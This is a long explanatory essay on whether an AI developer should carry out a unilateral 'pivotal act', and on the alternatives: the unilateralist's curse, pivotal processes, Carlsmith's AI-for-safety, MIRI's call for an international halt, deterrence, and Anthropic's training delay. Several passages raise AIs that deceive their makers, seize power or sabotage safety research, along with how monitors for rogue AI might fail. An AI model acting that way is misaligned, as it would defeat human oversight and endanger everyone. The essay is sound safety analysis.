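If the team gets hold of a powerful technology, its members will feel pressure to make a difference at last, and to act before competitors can shut them down or defend themselves. Critch feared that this pressure would lead them to do something rash. They would be rushing at the point when they most needed time to check their own AI.

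The plan also affects competitors. A developer that expects the winner of the AI race to control the future will take more risks to win. Staff who leave the developer planning to act alone will tell other companies that it is willing to invade their property. Employees at those companies may even fear for their lives, since a raid on hardware could go wrong. Critch expected frightened competitors to become more desperate and less careful.

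These were predictions about organisations that, as far as Critch knew, did not exist. He was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to want such an act. One commenter doubted that the intention to carry one out would make much difference to the race, because companies already had many reasons to hurry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports one such reason, that American laboratories and policymakers feared losing the lead to China if they slowed down alone. But a company that could survive coming second in a commercial race could not survive the destruction of its computers, so a plan to destroy them could make even a fierce race more dangerous.

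### Whether the developer must do everything itself

Critch had heard dozens of people defend such plans with a shorter version of Yudkowsky's argument. They argued that AGI could cause human extinction, and probably would if the first group to build a safe AGI let other projects continue, so that group should use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware.

Critch accepted both premises, though he preferred "the world allows" to "the group allows". He rejected the conclusion because it assumes that the developer must do everything itself. On the way to AGI, a company will probably develop other surprising AI capabilities. It can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible or harmless, and those outsiders can help regulate the technology. He later developed this alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, where many institutions share the work.

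He still thought humanity should have some means of destroying AI hardware in emergencies, such as when an AGI has escaped onto the internet or a country is building one recklessly. His example was a non-nuclear device that people could deploy quickly and widely to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. This would do much less damage to everything else than explosives would.

But he did not want AGI developers to plan to build it. An AGI that recommends an attack on other people's property might be deceiving its makers, and the plan would cause the racing and fear he had described. Similarly, a town may want its fire brigade to be able to break down doors without wanting one shopkeeper to have that power over the other shops.

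### Whether outsiders will help

One commenter replied that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." They pointed out that people who expect the United Nations to act seldom favour acting alone. Those who do favour it expect that most institutions will never take the danger seriously, so it's no use telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations.

Another commenter pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make germs more dangerous to study them. Governments had seen frightening results and had plenty of ideas for regulation, but there was still no worldwide ban. The commenter expected AI to be harder to stop, because people know what a plague looks like and there is far more money in AI. Yudkowsky told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, which he said should be vastly simpler. Someone else answered that governments might react more strongly to an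 AI that could overthrow them than to germs that mainly threaten individuals.

About a year later, the commenter who had raised gain-of-function research conceded that the world had moved slightly closer to stopping work on more capable AI, though a ban still looked unlikely. Outsiders have become more involved since then. Nolan (2026) reports, in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that these workers asked the US government in July for help with a plan to slow AI down. In September, the signatories of a letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026) urged all the leading laboratories to negotiate a pace of development that third parties could verify, while conceding that AI would probably advance faster than governments were acting. In *Government control of AI has begun*, Hashim describes the White House deciding by itself who gets access to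 dangerous AI capabilities, and warns that it can't keep making up the rules as it goes.

Critch was therefore right that stronger AI would get outsiders involved. But requests and improvised decisions in one country fall far short of an agreement that stops every dangerous project, which his critics thought impossible.

### Comparing the alternatives

Some commenters accepted the drawbacks on Critch's list but said he had not compared acting alone with trying to get the major governments to act together. In their view, a plan to act alone is the better choice, despite its drawbacks, if it reduces the risk of extinction by more. Critch objected that one of these commenters was leaving out the panic that preparing for the act would cause. The commenter answered that aiming to act alone made a pivotal act more likely to succeed "by multiple orders of magnitude", even after allowing for other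 people's reactions.

Whether a developer's plan to act alone helps depends heavily on how likely governments are to stop every dangerous project together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that governments have a 10 per cent chance. The developer's plan has a 1 per cent chance of working if governments fail, but the mistrust it causes lowers their chance to 8 per cent. The total chance of success then falls from 10 per cent to about 8.9 per cent. If governments instead start with a 0.1 per cent chance, and mistrust again removes a fifth of it, the plan raises the total to about 1.1 per cent. The calculation leaves out the chance that the developer's own AI kills everyone, which would count further against the plan.

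Another commenter saw a trade-off between technical and political ability, rather than a choice between two plans as the others had. At the extremes, someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political ability, and a ruler who already controlled the world would need no technical ability. Any realistic plan needs some of both, and people with less of one need more of the other. Critch liked this framing.

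A strong argument against acting alone is that it requires a more powerful AI, which is harder to align. Governments that agree with each other can close chip factories by law and send inspectors into data centres with little help from AI. A team without their support has to disable the same facilities by stealth or force, then protect itself from every state it has offended. For much the same reason, one commenter doubted that acting alone was any easier than convincing governments.

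One commenter suggested that nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but that good people who happen to have an AI capable of one should go ahead. The commenter admitted that a team might act before it was sure of its own AI. But the team could weigh that risk against the risk of waiting, and the commenter asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to systematically misjudge the two.

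### The unilateralist's curse

One argument against planning to act alone applies even if no team is biased. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered several agents who can each take a step that affects everyone. They all want what is best for everyone, and their estimates of the step's value are right on average. But the step happens if any one of them takes it, and the one who does is usually the one who overestimates its value most.

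Let *V* be the step's true value. Each of *N* agents estimates it as *V* plus an independent random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the probability that one agent mistakes a harmful step for a good one is

*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)

and the probability that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Suppose that a pivotal act would do more harm than good, and that the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that someone carries it out anyway is:

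| Developers able to act | If the true value is −1 | If the true value is −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% |

The value of a pivotal act depends on how soon someone else would destroy the world and on whether the developer's own AI is aligned. Both are very hard to judge, so the developer that acts will tend to be one that is unusually alarmed about its competitors and unusually confident in its own work.

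The unilateralist's curse can apply even if only one developer has a strong enough AI. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some agents may be unable to take a step only because they once judged it a bad idea and stopped developing the means. A laboratory that has spent years preparing for a pivotal act is in this sense the most enthusiastic member of a much larger group.

The figures in the table probably exaggerate how much the risk grows with the number of developers. Developers read the same research and train similar models, so they would often make similar errors. If they all made exactly the same error, the chance that someone would carry out a harmful act with a value of −1 would stay at 16 per cent however many developers there were. But they could not then correct the error by consulting each other.

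Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which agents become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the curse. They can share their evidence, or defer to existing laws or a majority vote. If they can't communicate, each can imagine how such a vote would go, or require a higher estimate of a step's value before acting. When the true values of possible steps are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold for four agents is 1 instead of 0. The higher threshold cuts the chance that one of them takes a step worth −1 from 50 per cent to 9 per cent, while a step worth +1 still goes ahead 94 per cent of the time. With five agents, a majority vote cuts the chance of taking the harmful step from 58 per cent to 3 per cent.

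The curse works in reverse when any one agent can block a step, as each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can by vetoing a resolution. Suppose a resolution to stop dangerous AI projects is worth +1, and each member vetoes it if they judge its value to be below zero. At least one member will veto it 58 per cent of the time, even if all five want only the common good. Plans that need everyone's consent therefore fail too often, for the same reason that people acting alone go ahead too often.

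Supporters of a pivotal act can use the argument too. A single developer can also switch on a powerful AGI without the others, and the most optimistic developer will probably do it first, which is the danger a pivotal act is meant to end.

### What history says about acting alone

In 1859, the landowner Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia for hunting, something many others could have done but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues contrast such cases with the decision by American microbiologists in 1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, the following year, where scientists broadly agreed on safety guidelines.

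But Bostrom and colleagues also discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most officials with access presumably thought nobody should leak them. Bostrom and colleagues admit it is "not at all clear" that history would have gone better if everyone had followed their principle. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this admission to defend people who act without society's consent.

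Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successes may be easier to remember than failures. They also argue that people in past centuries may have been so deferential that the unilateralist's curse brought them closer to the right amount of independent action. The historical record is in any case a poor guide to acts that nobody would survive if they went wrong, because people survived failures like Austin's release of rabbits and could respond to them.

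### Who may decide for everyone

A vote among AGI developers would leave out nearly everyone a pivotal act affects. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a case where two of the three agents able to take a step favour it, while nearly all of the millions it would affect oppose it. They do not settle who should get a vote. The legitimacy objection to pivotal acts is that a private team has no right to make such a decision for everyone else, even if its judgement is correct.

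The danger that small groups could use AI to seize power makes this objection more serious. Coups have always needed soldiers and officials, some of whom might refuse to take part. Plotters whose AI did this work would not need their cooperation. In a forum discussion, one participant argued that such coups would also make it easier for a misaligned AI to take power for itself. The plotters would have to trust the AI with the takeover and could not easily have people monitor it. A team that carried out a pivotal act in secret would have the same problem.

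Some people would avoid concentrated power by giving everyone the technology. In July 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as protection against control by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). But a technology that everyone has is harder to monitor. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) does not treat either concentrated or widely spread power as automatically safe, because the consequences depend on accountability, institutional limits and whether people can contest decisions. If a pivotal act is planned in secret, people outside the team cannot contest it in time to stop it.

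### Soares's answer

MIRI's Soares often heard this objection when he said that some people would probably have to carry out a pivotal act. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Soares (2022) agreed that a small group must not directly decide how the future goes. He would have preferred a competent worldwide collaboration, and he supported more modest efforts to coordinate. But he did not expect such a collaboration in time, so he thought preventing a catastrophe would fall to whoever happened to be able to do it.

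As in MIRI's 2017 strategy, that group should first end the immediate danger and leave the long-term questions for later. Soares wanted it to hand those questions to a process that allows moral progress, rather than permanently fix its own opinions or those of its country or century.

He was fairly optimistic about the handover. Once there was no immediate risk of someone destroying the world, people could take as long as they needed to think. Researchers had already worked on ways to hand over the decision, and most people would prefer to leave room for their own views to improve. He also thought that a team able to align an AGI would have to be unusually competent and sane, and that such people were more likely to give up control.

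The point about competence is the weakest. Aligning an AGI takes technical skill, but that skill does not guarantee that someone will resist giving the system one more order. The people who align the AGI also may not be the ones who command it, since their employer or government could take control of it.

Commenters also objected that there is no neutral way to work out what people would want if they thought for longer. Many methods are possible, and anyone who picks one relies on their own values. A defender of the essay answered that Soares never asked for a process free of human values, only that the operators not favour their own present values over other people's, or over those that humanity might develop later. This is a reasonable standard, but the operators would still choose whose wishes to count and how to combine them.

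The other objection was about trust. A commenter under *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* wrote that any country affected by even the smallest pivotal act would see it as an act of war. The commenter argued that most groups that seized power while promising to look after people went on to abuse it terribly, though most sincerely believed they were helping. Nobody, therefore, would or should believe a team's promise to give power back. A government that took the plan seriously would at least detain the team. Others would try to steal the technology, which bad people could use as well as good ones.

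Soares's distinction between protecting the future and shaping it does not fully answer this objection. To keep the world safe until the handover, the team would have to decide which AI projects were dangerous, how to enforce the ban and when to lift it. These decisions would immediately affect billions of people, whatever happened in the long run. The team's promise to give up its power would also not show that it intended to, since a team that planned to keep its power would promise the same thing.

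## Reaching the same safety through many actors

Critch objected to having one team carry out a pivotal act, but he still thought humanity needed a change that large. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he called the change itself a pivotal outcome, and he used "pivotal process" for the combined work of several states and companies that each bring about part of it.

Critch's example of a pivotal outcome is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure, and a network of emitters could use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI agents. A single laboratory that imposed this system on the world would perform a pivotal act. But one company could instead design the emitters, another could build them, and each country could install them on its own territory. Critch admitted that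 the system would need many improvements before it made anyone safe. He used it only to show that either one actor or many could bring about the same result.

He thought the process would be safer because it doesn't change the whole world at once. If the first country's emitters disable a hospital by mistake, other countries can hold off until engineers fix the fault. He also thought it would be easier, because it avoids the fear and mistrust that a plan to act alone creates. He didn't predict that humanity would solve the coordination problems involved.

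### Who would run the emitters

Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded mild only because Critch had left out the enforcement. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He called the operator a "world global dictatorship" and asked whether it would stay friendly to its citizens. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are. He added that nobody could tell whether Critch's proposal was less frightening until Critch gave more detail.

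Many countries can share the work of building the emitters, but someone still has to decide which computers look dangerous. If each country decides for itself, a government that shelters a dangerous project can leave its own emitters off. If an outside body decides, it needs power over governments that disagree with it. But this body need not be a dictatorship. Many states already admit international inspectors to their nuclear sites, although some have refused or cheated.

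Yudkowsky had also asked whether the security would hold against attacks on the chips themselves, such as Rowhammer, which corrupts a computer's memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring parts of it. A commenter who had spent a career on hardware and software systems thought people overrated these attacks, because the attacker has to know the exact hardware and software and the target has to run the attacker's code. The commenter sketched a safer monitoring system, in which many separate computers inspect internet traffic and can send only short alerts in a fixed format to a central machine that outsiders can't reach. A person reviews each alert before anyone acts on it.

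The commenter was more worried about whether "evidence of a rogue AI" meant anything that a computer could look for. If the system checked a billion computers once a day and wrongly flagged one in a million, people would have to review 1,000 false alarms every day. To get only one false alarm a year, the system could make at most one mistake in 365 billion checks. Another participant noted that engineers would have to keep updating the detector as AI improved, and that each update would give an attacker a new way in.

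Mistakes would also be serious. The commenter believed that a non-nuclear pulse weapon still needs an explosive charge, so the system would in effect fire missiles. If it detected a rogue AI in China or Russia, it might have to fire one into a country that had never agreed to the plan.

### Whether to rule out single acts

A defender of pivotal acts welcomed the search for something less destructive than burning all GPUs, and would have chosen a process involving many actors if one turned out to be most likely to work. But they didn't want to rule out single acts in advance. When a plan has many steps and participants, it can be hard to see which step matters most, and that makes the plan's flaws harder to find. Committees might also slow down the most careful developers while careless ones carry on.

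The defender distinguished two meanings of "safer". Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration kept tests off the market. This prevented any harm the tests might have caused, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, developers who never attempt a drastic act can't cause a disaster by attempting one, but they may still die in a disaster that someone else causes.

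The comparison works only if the drastic act would probably succeed. A bad COVID test misleads one patient, whereas a failed pivotal act could kill everyone, so the case for letting other people check the plan first is much stronger.

### The "wrong-way reduction" objection

One participant in a forum discussion wanted people to stop using the term "pivotal act", calling it a "wrong-way reduction". The writer David Chapman uses that phrase for replacing a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder. The critic thought finding one act that ends the danger from AI was harder than the messy problem of reducing the danger, even though it sounds tidier and people can invent vivid stories about it, such as tiny robots destroying GPUs.

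The critic's main comparison was with nuclear power. A SWAT team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by landing in the control room, shooting everyone and shutting down the plant. Engineers instead make power plants safe by intervening at many points where something could go wrong, and by adding layers of protection so that one failure doesn't lead to the next. The critic accepted that heroic acts sometimes work, but thought most safety comes from other measures.

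The critic also thought the term encouraged other sharp divisions. People who sort actions into pivotal and non-pivotal may also sort AIs into those strong enough for a pivotal act and those too weak to matter. They may then dismiss a research tool because it works only on the weak ones. The critic preferred to look for forces that pull developers towards safety, such as profit or professional culture, but did not claim that these would be enough. For example, companies may invest in alignment because aligned systems are more useful to customers.

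A supporter of the term replied that AGI is a new kind of event, and that people can't use a rule of thumb about complex systems to determine whether AGI is an exception to it. If it is, the supporter argued, relying on the rule will kill them. The supporter suspected that vague plans seem more hopeful mainly because nobody has worked out where they fail. Another participant agreed that people could drop the term, but pointed out that many helpful-sounding plans don't end the danger, even when combined.

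The comparison with nuclear power is more convincing for one company's AI than for AI worldwide. A plant's engineers control the whole plant and can learn from accidents at other plants. Nobody controls every AI project, and some developers may refuse to add any layers of protection. But the supporter's reply shows only that people shouldn't assume no single act would work, not that anyone can find one that does.

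### Carlsmith's thousand small contributions

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worked out a more detailed alternative in two essays from March 2025. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* gives each developer a "capability frontier", the most powerful AI it has built so far, and a "safety range", the most powerful AI it could build safely. If *C* is the frontier and *S* is the top of the safety range, the world avoids disaster as long as

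*C*ᵢ ≤ *S*ᵢ for every developer *i*

Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where some walls have slime that releases poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime, which represents what Carlsmith calls safety progress and raises *S*. Their weak torch helps them spot the slime and represents risk evaluation, which estimates *C* and *S*. They must also be able to stop walking. This represents capability restraint, which keeps *C* from passing *S*.

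In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith argues that AI could do alignment research, check that important software has no security holes, forecast the effects of a new model, or design chips that let inspectors see how a company is using them. It could also help rival companies or states negotiate limits. The contributions can come from different people and AIs, and none has to be decisive. Carlsmith calls the combined result a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts", and credits Christiano with the underlying point.

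Carlsmith describes two competing feedback loops. In one, AI helps developers build more capable AI. In the other, safe AI improves safety research and restraint, which gives people safe access to more capable AI. If AI helps only with building more capable AI, safety research will quickly fall behind. The second loop has to either outpace the first or slow it down.

The best time for this work is what Carlsmith calls the "sweet spot". It has two conditions:

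1. AIs are capable enough to radically improve safety research, risk evaluation and restraint, provided that people can get them to do it.
2. AIs have no way to disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken.

If developers can slow down for only a limited time, Carlsmith suggests doing so in the sweet spot, because AI can then make the extra time much more productive. But he doubts that their capacity for restraint is fixed, since practice at slowing down earlier might make it easier to do again. He also thinks people are right to distrust a developer that moves quickly towards the danger while promising to stop at the last moment.

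The sweet spot could be short. Suppose AIs enter it when they can do tasks of a certain length, and become able to disempower humanity when they can do tasks 16 times as long. That is four doublings, which would take about 14 months at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. If the factor is only four, it would take about seven months. Developers would have twice as long if they halved the pace.

METR's findings about Anthropic suggest that developers may already be in or near the sweet spot, since AI is speeding up research there and its limited capabilities probably keep the risk low. But the measured speedup is in capabilities, the feedback loop that Carlsmith wants safety work to outpace.

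There may also be no sweet spot, because any AI that could help enough might already be able to take over. People might be unable to tell good safety research from bad, or AIs that want power might sabotage safety research while working hard on everything else. Yudkowsky's claim that skill at research brings skill at gaining power also threatens Carlsmith's plan, since it implies that AIs capable enough to help would soon be able to take over.

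A commenter asked which developer's frontier and safety range the model describes, since humanity's survival depends on every developer's. Carlsmith acknowledges this and notes that the fear of falling behind can push each developer to take more risks. Contributions from careful developers won't protect people from a careless one unless some of those contributions defend against its AI or make it stop. Carlsmith says AI could help with enforcement, even by assisting armies, so Yudkowsky's questions about who would use force and against whom apply to this proposal too.

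### MIRI's turn to an international halt

MIRI, where the idea of a pivotal act took hold, now wants governments to stop AI development. Its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024) explains that, until recently, MIRI had more hope of stopping the spread of AGI with the help of an aligned AI than through an international agreement, which had always seemed obviously difficult to get and enforce. MIRI held this view even though alignment research had made little progress.

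MIRI's view changed in 2023 for two reasons. It had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-4 was more impressive than some of its staff had expected. The public and politicians had also responded to its warnings better than it had expected. At one US Senate forum, the majority leader opened by asking everyone to estimate the probability of a doomsday scenario. MIRI began to prioritize policy and public communication over research. It considered such efforts "very unlikely to save us", but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to succeed.

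These reasons concern the chances of success, not Critch's objection that planning a pivotal act creates mistrust. The first step in MIRI's plan is still, as in 2017, to end the period in which any AGI project might cause a catastrophe. But governments would now do this by law, without waiting for a limited AI to make it possible.

Even after a halt, Yudkowsky and Soares do not think people should try to align a superhuman AI, at least with their present abilities. They would first enhance human intelligence, for example by uploading people, and leave alignment to the enhanced people. Yudkowsky's fifty uploaded researchers remain part of the plan, but no AI would build the machine that uploads them. Soares added that officials could more easily judge whether such enhancement had succeeded than whether a superhuman AI was safe to build.

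Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the new priorities. Lisa Thiergart thought MIRI could contribute more through research, especially on safety standards that regulators could use. A reader of the update thought MIRI had given up on alignment too soon, since perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach. The reader argued that a field can look stuck until shortly before a breakthrough, and gave the example of physicists, who searched for the ether for decades before Einstein showed that they didn't need it.

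MIRI has since hardened its position. It writes on its website that "the only reasonable response" is to stop AI development altogether until someone has solved the alignment problem. If governments won't agree to stop yet, MIRI wants them to build an "off switch", the laws and technology they would need to impose a halt later.

### What a halt would have to control

Scher, Abecassis and other MIRI governance researchers drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition of countries would limit how much computation anyone may use to train an AI, but people could keep using today's safe applications. The coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored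 facility. The coalition would use export controls, sanctions and visa bans to pressure countries that stayed out.

The treaty would also restrict research, because limits on chips alone would weaken each year as better algorithms let people do more with fewer chips. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, 16 chips could do the work of almost 3,900 after five years and about 105,000 after eight.

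Research is harder to monitor than chips, which inspectors can count. The draft relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers. A later paper by MIRI's team, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), looks at how inspectors could check that researchers are complying, but leaves open which research to ban. One candidate is research on training an AI across many scattered computers, because such training would be easier to hide from inspectors.

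This is far more specific than the AI immune system, since it states what inspectors would look for and how much an owner may keep. It only partly answers Yudkowsky's question to Critch about countries that refuse, because a government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting dominance might put up with sanctions and visa bans for a few years.

A treaty that lasted long enough would count as a pivotal act. In another forum discussion, one participant doubted that such a treaty would last with existing enforcement methods, but thought limited AIs could strengthen it by improving computer security and chip monitoring. The other participant replied that no government agency, let alone several governments, would agree to use superhumanly powerful enforcement tools. Whoever used them would take nearly everyone else by surprise, and the resulting conflict might make extinction more likely.

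Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the *AI 2027* scenario that Buterin answered, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring more openness from laboratories, and spreading power across more companies and countries. This would give alignment researchers about 14 years, but nobody knows whether they will be ready by then.

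### Deterrence between rival states

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes deterring states from seeking dominance through AI with the threat that rivals will sabotage any project that attempts it. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Carlsmith lists it among the possible intermediate goals for AI safety, as a way of enforcing restraint.

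Deterrence can begin without a treaty. It also rules out a secret pivotal act by a company, since a company able to disable every other country's computers would be an obvious target. But states can sabotage only the projects they know about and can reach. They would have to find these projects largely by spying, without the access to data centres that a treaty would give inspectors.

A rival may also attack a project whose AI is aligned, because it would fear a superintelligence that obeys its enemy. If any of several states can stop a project, the project can continue only if the most suspicious of them allows it. Deterrence could therefore prevent even a careful project from ever finishing, and an attack on a data centre could start a war.

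It also conflicts with Carlsmith's suggestion to use AI to make the world's software much harder to hack, because, as he notes, the less aggressive forms of deterrence rely on cyberattacks. If AI closed the security holes, states that still wanted to stop a rival's project might have to bomb it.

### How much time one developer's delay buys

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no particular incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. They are also rarely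 more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese companies.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model predicts the 42-day delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is much shorter than the delay because Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its research.

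Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help with research on more capable AI. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated the effect of both, as did Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*:

| Measure | What it postpones | By how long | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
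| 14-day wait for every model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |

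A waiting period can delay superintelligence by more than its length because it applies to each new model in turn. The delay isn't much longer, though, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All the estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Even so, none comes close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped to gain from a slower pace.

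Anthropic wanted more from the delay than the estimates measure. Its security staff get the full six weeks to protect the model's weights, however little the delay slows AI research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also argues that careful practices spread to other companies, as they did when new recruits explained to the companies they had turned down why they chose Anthropic. This spread is one of the forces towards safety that the critic of pivotal acts wanted people to look for. If several competitors copied the waiting period, it would achieve more than Anthropic's delay alone.

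Some readers of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) doubted that the delay was real. One wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another thought Anthropic was right not to stop alone. If things have an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly, and only 60 per cent when a rival does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. But if every company believes it is the careful one, they can all use this reasoning to keep going.

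Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead.
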